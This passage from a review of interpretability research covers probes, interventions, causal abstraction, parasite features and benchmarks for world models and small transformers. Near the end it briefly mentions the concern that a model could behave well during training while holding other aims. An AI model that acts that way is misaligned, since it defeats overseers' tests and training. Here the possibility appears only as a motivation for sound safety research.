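Zhang intervened by pushing the activations in the sixth of IRIS's ten transformer layers along the probe directions. Stronger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations, but the test is too weak to establish that. Stronger pushes in almost any direction would change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also records only how much the prediction changed, whereas an edit like those in the Othello studies would have to move the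 ball to a chosen place in the predicted frame.

Such experiments need software that can edit an internal state and then run the simulator forward. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) released a toolkit for this, WorldModelLens, in *One Lens, Many Worlds*. It gives DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, IRIS and several other designs a common interface, so researchers can write an analysis once and apply it to all of them. It can replay a recorded episode with altered activations and show how the predicted future changes. The toolkit is an early version, and its developers have so far applied it in depth only to I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions.

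### Testing the dynamics without a reward

Researchers can also test prediction separately from control by examining only a network's outputs. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of simple physical scenes, such as a swinging pendulum or colliding balls, each of which isolates one kind of motion. The benchmark has no rewards, and the training data do not depend on how well an agent plays. The networks receive the complete state, including velocities, so prediction errors cannot come from a failure to interpret images.

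The researchers trained four kinds of dynamics model, gave each ten true steps, and compared its next 90 predictions with the simulator's output. The table shows mean squared errors for three tasks, including the Atari game Pong. The scales differ, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Dynamics model | Rotating body | Circular motion | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model from DreamerV3 | 0.084 | 0.823 | 1,095 |
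| Transformer | 0.023 | 0.978 | 546 |
| MoSim | 0.0000001 | 0.0012 | 2,684 |
| Diffusion model | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 333 |

MoSim learns how fast the state is changing instead of the next state, and its inputs are identified as positions or velocities. It was by far the most accurate in the two physical scenes but the worst at Pong, where changes can be abrupt. Its errors also grew exponentially over longer rollouts. DreamerV3's recurrent model made much larger errors in the physical scenes, which agrees with Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's finding that velocities are only part of the problem. The benchmark shows which motions a model predicts badly, but finding out which method of calculation produced the errors would require inspecting the model.

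### Building in dynamics that people can read

Instead of explaining a finished network, researchers can design one whose dynamics are easier to understand. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, tried this as a follow-up to the critical study, and both of that study's authors took part. Their encoder receives three images, and their dynamics network predicts the rate at which z changes, as MoSim does for the true state:

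ẑ′ = z + Δt f̂(z, a)

Training used rollouts of 10 to 40 steps so that small errors could accumulate and affect the loss. An added loss term prevents collapse, using either SIGReg or a contrastive method. The contrastive method rewards the network for distinguishing the true future state from others.

The table compares the two versions with the earlier designs, all trained on images. LRC is the average for predictions one second ahead, and the maximum reward is 1,000.

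| Network | LRC | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec, SIGReg | 96.1% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, contrastive | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

The contrastive version controls two of the three systems without learning from rewards, using about 300,000 parameters compared with 5 to 18 million for the earlier designs. CartPole from images remains unsolved. The rewards are not directly comparable, because world2vec's controller needs images of the goal. For Reacher, the researchers had to calculate how the arm should be bent to touch the target and then draw the arm in that position. LeWM's score of zero is also hard to compare with its good CartPole score in the earlier study, which used shorter predictions and different training data.

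World2vec trains on almost exactly what LRC measures, so the state probes are an important check. On CartPole, lengthening the training rollouts from one step to 20 raised the SIGReg version's LRC from 0 to 86 per cent, but the R² for decoding the true state stayed at about 38 per cent. The internal state had become much more predictable but no more informative about the true state. The contrastive version with 40-step training reached an R² of 80 per cent but still did not preserve the full state.

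The dynamics network in these control experiments is an ordinary MLP, so its calculations are still hard to read. To make the dynamics readable, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the MLP with a short list of polynomial terms and added a penalty for using many of them. They tested this on 71 chaotic systems without actions, using observations that scrambled the true variables. The polynomial version predicted about as well as an MLP, and for one system, SprottA, the researchers could write out the equations it had learned. To translate those equations from the network's coordinates into the familiar variables, they needed the true states, which a scientist studying an unknown system would not have.

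Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, built in more physics. Their Physics-JEPA, published in November 2026, estimates position q and velocity v from two images, then calculates the motion from an equation with learned parts:

acceleration = −V′(q) − d(q)v

V is the learned potential energy, whose slope gives the force, and d is the learned damping coefficient, which is zero for systems without friction. Both curves can be plotted and compared with the textbook ones. The baseline is a similar network that predicts visual features step by step and decodes positions from them. Over 400 steps, or 20 seconds, learned mechanics cut the average angle error from 0.88 to 0.22 radians for a simple pendulum and from 1.13 to 0.04 for a damped one.

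These gains depend on a lot of supplied knowledge. Both networks learned from the true positions and velocities, and the mechanical part also received true accelerations. The researchers specified the form of the kinetic energy, including the complicated formula for a double pendulum. The visual network's own predictions were identical to the baseline's, because training the mechanical part did not change the rest. Physics-JEPA therefore gets better trajectories by bypassing the opaque predictor.

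Christou and colleagues also tested how much the energy equation contributes. They trained a replacement model that could predict any acceleration, using the same labels and the same method of stepping forward in time. Its angle error on the simple pendulum was 0.248 radians, compared with 0.215 for the energy version, so most of the improvement over the baseline does not require an energy equation. The equation mattered much more for keeping the energy constant, reducing drift about 39-fold.

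The learned equation is also specific to the pendulum used in training. When the researchers lengthened the damped pendulum's rod without retraining, the error in acceleration rose from 0.41 to 2.74 radians per second squared, though the baseline's error was still far larger, at 9.91.

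## When an account of the process can be trusted

Christou and colleagues knew the form of their network's equation because they had built it in. Researchers who infer a procedure from probes and edits don't have that guarantee, so they need a standard for deciding whether the network follows the procedure. One well-developed standard is *causal abstraction*, under which an algorithm describes a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network so that corresponding changes to a variable and its matched part always lead to the same output.

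### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the idea with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if both pairs match (A₁ with A₂, and A₃ with A₄) or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two inner variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, and B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair. The algorithm answers yes if B₁ = B₂.

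A slightly simplified version of their network has four neurons in its first layer:

h₁ = max(0, A₁ − A₂),  h₂ = max(0, A₂ − A₁),  h₃ = max(0, A₃ − A₄),  h₄ = max(0, A₄ − A₃)

Later neurons compute y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, and the network outputs yes if y is zero. No single neuron represents B₁, but h₁ and h₂ are equal exactly when the first pair matches, so we can map B₁ to h₁ and h₂ together, and B₂ to h₃ and h₄ together.

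1. Start from the input 1, 1, 0, 0. Both pairs match, so the algorithm and the network answer yes.
2. Choose another input, 1, 1, 1, 0, whose second pair differs.
3. In the algorithm, replace B₂ with its value for the other input, which is 0. B₁ is still 1, so the answer becomes no.
4. In the network, copy h₃ = 1 and h₄ = 0 from the run on the other input. Now y = |0 − 1| = 1, so the answer also becomes no.

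The algorithm and the network agree for every pair of inputs, because h₁ + h₂ always equals 1 − B₁ and h₃ + h₄ always equals 1 − B₂. If we matched B₁ to h₁ alone, they would sometimes disagree. For example, copying B₁ from a run on 1, 1, 0, 0 into a run on 0, 1, 0, 0 changes the algorithm's answer from no to yes, but copying h₁ leaves the network's answer the same, because h₁ is zero in both runs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

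In larger networks, a variable is rarely represented by neurons that represent nothing else. *Distributed alignment search* therefore learns new coordinates for the activations, usually by rotating them, and swaps some of those coordinates instead of whole neurons. It trains the rotation to make the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. Because of this training, a high score may partly reflect what the search constructed rather than how the network works, and several objections to the method are based on this problem.

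### Many explanations for one network

Even without a learned rotation, the criteria may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example uses two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

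Starting from the network, the researchers tried every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Starting from algorithms instead, the researchers tested two candidates, and both passed the interchange test perfectly, with 159 perfect matchings in all.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matchings rose from 8 to 3,700. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two equally small explanations that a symmetry of the model turns into each other.

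XOR is an extreme case, because its truth table has only four rows and many procedures fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Far fewer explanations probably fit a network that tracks a whole Othello board, though nobody has counted them. The circuit test is also lenient, since a circuit that can do the job alone passes even if the intact network doesn't rely on it.

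Accounts of how networks solve a task can differ partly because the networks themselves do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that networks trained on the same arithmetic task can learn different algorithms after small changes to the training setup, and sometimes run several imperfect copies in parallel. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss parts in one of two cases. If an output needs two parts together, damaging either one breaks it, but restoring one in a damaged run does not repair it. If either part is enough, restoring one repairs the output, but damaging one has no effect.

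The problem also occurs in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't be dismissed as several descriptions of one mechanism.

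One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare having several valid explanations to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities but the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that works, but that doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether the network updates a board or recomputes it.

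When one experiment fits more than one account of the process, it is better to make another measurement. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs systems that one experiment cannot distinguish, and reports that a further recording or intervention separates them in every case. It also shows that some claims are much easier to prove than others. Finding one circuit that works proves that a circuit of that size is sufficient, but proving that no smaller circuit would work requires ruling out all the smaller ones.

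### A matching flexible enough to fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the new coordinates to come from a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that without some such restriction, almost any algorithm that solves a task describes almost any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting of its activations that leads to it. A complicated enough reversible map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations, assigns the values the algorithm requires, and, after those values are swapped, produces activations that lead to the required output.

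The researchers showed that this also happens in practice. In their task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. The algorithm's inner variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was perfect even for models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, the accuracy for a model with 410 million parameters rose roughly as the model's own performance improved, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

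Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test more informative, but networks may not store everything linearly. Whether a representation looks nonlinear can also depend on which variables the analyst chooses, as it did with the disc colours in Othello. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing between a simple map, which may miss a variable, and a complex one, which may find a variable the network doesn't contain.

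They do suggest testing whether the map generalises. In their main experiments, the map worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that had not appeared in its training. Geiger and colleagues also emphasise generalisation in their response. They accept that, on a minimal definition, a network may implement an algorithm under a very contrived matching, but deny that this explains much. If a child has learned to tell whether two shapes or two faces match, we expect the same method to work with arrows. A good account of a network should support similar predictions, and a matching that works like a lookup table does not.

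This objection is less serious for most of the edits to game boards and street maps than for distributed alignment search. Researchers fitted the Othello probes to decode the board, not to produce correct moves after an edit. The moves matched the edited board but could easily have come out wrong, so the edits were a real test. The same is true of the taxi network, apart from the choice of which layer to edit and how strongly.

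### Linear matchings can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear matching can produce a false explanation. Its example is the absurd rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. A simplified version with two numbers shows how a network can appear to follow the rule.

Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Let n be negative for a singular subject and positive for a plural one. The later layers choose the verb from n alone. An experimenter uses the coordinates u = g + n/2 and v = g, a reversible linear transformation of g and n.

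For "the man", g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1.5 and v = −1. For "the woman", g = 1 and n = −1, so u = 0.5. The experimenter copies u = 0.5 into the sentence about the man and leaves v unchanged. Converting back gives g = −1 and n = 3. The network now chooses a plural verb, as the absurd rule predicts, although it never uses gender to choose verbs. The edit has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The researchers call this a *parasite feature*, and they found one for this rule in a real language model, Pythia-1B.

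That rule is implausible, but they also found a parasite feature for a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, replacing its "carry" value with "no carry" from another sum should change its answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rotation alone could not reliably produce this change, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates made it work.

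The researchers mapped the plane of those two coordinates and found that sums with a carry differed from sums without one along one diagonal, while moving along the other diagonal changed the answer. Removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random planes had almost no effect. The model therefore does not seem to depend on this plane for ordinary addition, unless other parts compensate for the loss.

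Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion earlier, in which an edit works through a direction that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly in such a direction. Their reply does not support the gender rule, because the two linked directions have no relevant connection, regardless of what later layers do with them.

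The plane also suggests checking whether unedited sentences already lie in the regions that produce their verbs. They did in a comparison case, ordinary agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb. A genuine variable should have this property, and removing the variable should usually impair the network's performance. The taxi network's compass clearly passes this removal test.

### Which decodable state does a network use?

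Vafa and colleagues object that probes can't show which of several decodable states a network uses, but an intervention sometimes can. Suppose we can decode both the walker's position and its set of legal moves. Changing the encoded position from 2 to 3 leaves the legal moves the same, so the next prediction doesn't show which state the network uses. If we then feed in "left", an edited network that tracks position should put the walker at 2 and allow another move to the left. Without the edit, the walker would be at 1, where that move is illegal. If the edited network allows it, the edit must have changed more than the set of legal moves.

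The reply works only if researchers think of both descriptions and find an experiment where their predictions differ. The inductive bias probe has an advantage here because it tests only whether two histories lead to the same state, so it gives the same result whether we label discs black and white or "mine" and "theirs". Its drawback is that it requires retraining the network.

### Networks with a planted algorithm

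In a small world, researchers know the true state but not the procedure by which a trained network finds it. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers to follow procedures fixed beforehand, so that others can test whether their interpretability methods recover those procedures. Most of the procedures come from short programs. The existing tool Tracr can translate such programs directly into transformer parameters, but the resulting networks are unrealistic because most of their parameters are zero and they have no superposition.

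Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to behave like the translated ones, with penalties for three kinds of error:

- a wrong answer to an ordinary input
- disagreement with the program after a swap of matched parts
- a changed answer after a swap of a part that the program doesn't need

The last penalty was essential, because networks trained without it passed the interchange test perfectly even though parts outside the planted circuit still affected their answers. A perfect score on the matched parts therefore doesn't show that the rest of the network has no effect on the answers.

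In a comparison of methods for finding circuits in 16 of the networks, Automatic Circuit Discovery, which intervenes on individual connections, did clearly better than Subnetwork Probing. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, did about as well as Automatic Circuit Discovery, but a simpler version did poorly. The networks had unusually small gradients, though, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

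When the researchers replaced activations with zero, parts of the network outside the planted circuit affected the output. They note that this could mean the circuits are not entirely correct, but also that many researchers consider replacement with zero unreliable. Each network also performs only one small task and has too few features to be a good test of sparse autoencoders. Even when a network is trained to match one algorithm, another algorithm may match it equally well. The benchmark can show that a method fails to find a known circuit, but success on it is weaker evidence that the method would work on a large network.

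### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested Vafa and colleagues' other objection, that a network's internals may not reflect its behaviour on new data. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either was properly nested, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting.

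The two rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't correctly nested. The researchers kept 1,000 strings of this type for testing. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, but some counted brackets, some checked the nesting, and a few one-layer networks classified the new strings by their first bracket alone.

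The researchers used a network's attention on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. Some networks had an attention head that distinguished positions by whether closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. These networks were more likely to check the nesting on the new strings. This held among two-layer networks and among three-layer networks, while one-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

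However, the heads did not always help the network apply the rule. Li and colleagues removed the attention pattern by forcing attention to spread evenly over the string. Accuracy on the new strings then fell, as expected, in networks whose heads consistently attended to the violations. But it rose in networks whose heads switched between violations and other places depending on the end of the string. Those switching heads were a sign that the network had learned to check nesting, but they interfered with that check on unfamiliar strings.

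The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A part may therefore seem unimportant when researchers remove it and test the network on familiar data, but still matter a great deal on other data. This limits what we can conclude from an ablation that has little effect in any of the small worlds, where most tests use ordinary games or rides.

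In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be correct. On unfamiliar inputs, methods that used features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted this better than methods that ignored causal roles. One of the tasks, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and the unfamiliar versions change the currency.

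The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network had learned, while Huang and colleagues predicted whether a particular answer would be right. Both are evidence that a network's internals can sometimes predict its behaviour on new data. The taxi network is also evidence of this, since the wrong intersection that was active predicted which illegal moves would follow. But Li and colleagues already knew which rules were possible, and they could compare hundreds of networks trained on the same task. Someone studying a single large model usually has neither advantage.

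### From known worlds to large models

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three steps in reverse engineering a network: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. A small world helps most with the last two steps. Researchers can use the rules of Othello to label the data for a probe, work out the correct moves after an edit, and find what is missing, such as a square whose contents the probe can't read.

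When a language model is trained on a large part of the internet, nobody can list the full state of everything its training text describes, so nobody can measure what fraction of that state the model represents. Researchers can still probe for a quantity they have chosen, or describe a small world in the prompt, as Balcells and colleagues and Lepori and colleagues did. Such experiments show whether a large model can represent a small world, but not how it represents the larger one described in its training text.

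Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers still have to check what the features mean. In the maze networks, they could do so by editing a passage, but a broad concept in a language model often has no equally clear test. Li and colleagues also point out that the features an autoencoder finds depend strongly on its training data.

Size alone probably won't remove the ambiguity either. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with more than 100,000 parameters to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That is still tiny by modern standards, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in large models, but it gives no sign that it disappears as networks grow.

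In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding models makes them safer. They think it is worth trying because behavioural tests and safety training may miss a model that behaves well during training but has other aims. They also warn that a partial or incorrect explanation could create false confidence. They list incomplete explanations, scaling, and transfer to designs other than transformers among the open problems, and recommend combining internal evidence with behavioural tests.

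### Would reading the world model be enough for alignment?

Thane Ruthenis argues more ambitiously in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that decoding an AI's world model would go most of the way towards aligning the AI, or making it pursue what people intend. A capable AI needs an accurate model of the world, and many of its other parts have to use that model, so Ruthenis expects the model to be a fairly separate module with a consistent format. If it also contains concepts that people recognise, we could learn to read all of it without first decoding all of the AI's goals and habits. We could then use those concepts to specify what the AI should aim for.

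Small networks give some support to this argument, which depends on a consistent format. Othello networks appear to build one representation of the board that later layers share, and networks trained on two versions of the game seem to use much the same code for both.

The concepts a network uses may not be the ones people expect. The Sudoku network stored its information mainly by row, column and box, and the digit in each cell was harder to read. Researchers recognised this arrangement because they knew the rules of Sudoku. An advanced AI might organise its knowledge around concepts people don't have words for yet. A probe for a familiar concept could then give a misleading approximation.

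A world model also does not contain everything that determines behaviour. Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts alongside its board representation late in the game. The taxi network's representation of where to go is separate from its map, so reading the map alone would not reveal where the taxi is heading. Ruthenis's proposal can partly avoid this problem because it would use the world model to specify a new goal instead of discovering the existing one. But developers would also need a reliable way to make the AI pursue that goal, which reading the model doesn't provide.

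The hardest objection to answer at present is that an AI's developers would need to verify that they had read its concepts correctly, including in situations that have never occurred. Parasite features show that an edit can produce exactly the predicted behaviour even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Researchers can check a decoded Othello board against the real one after every move, but there is no agreed answer to check against for a concept such as human wellbeing.
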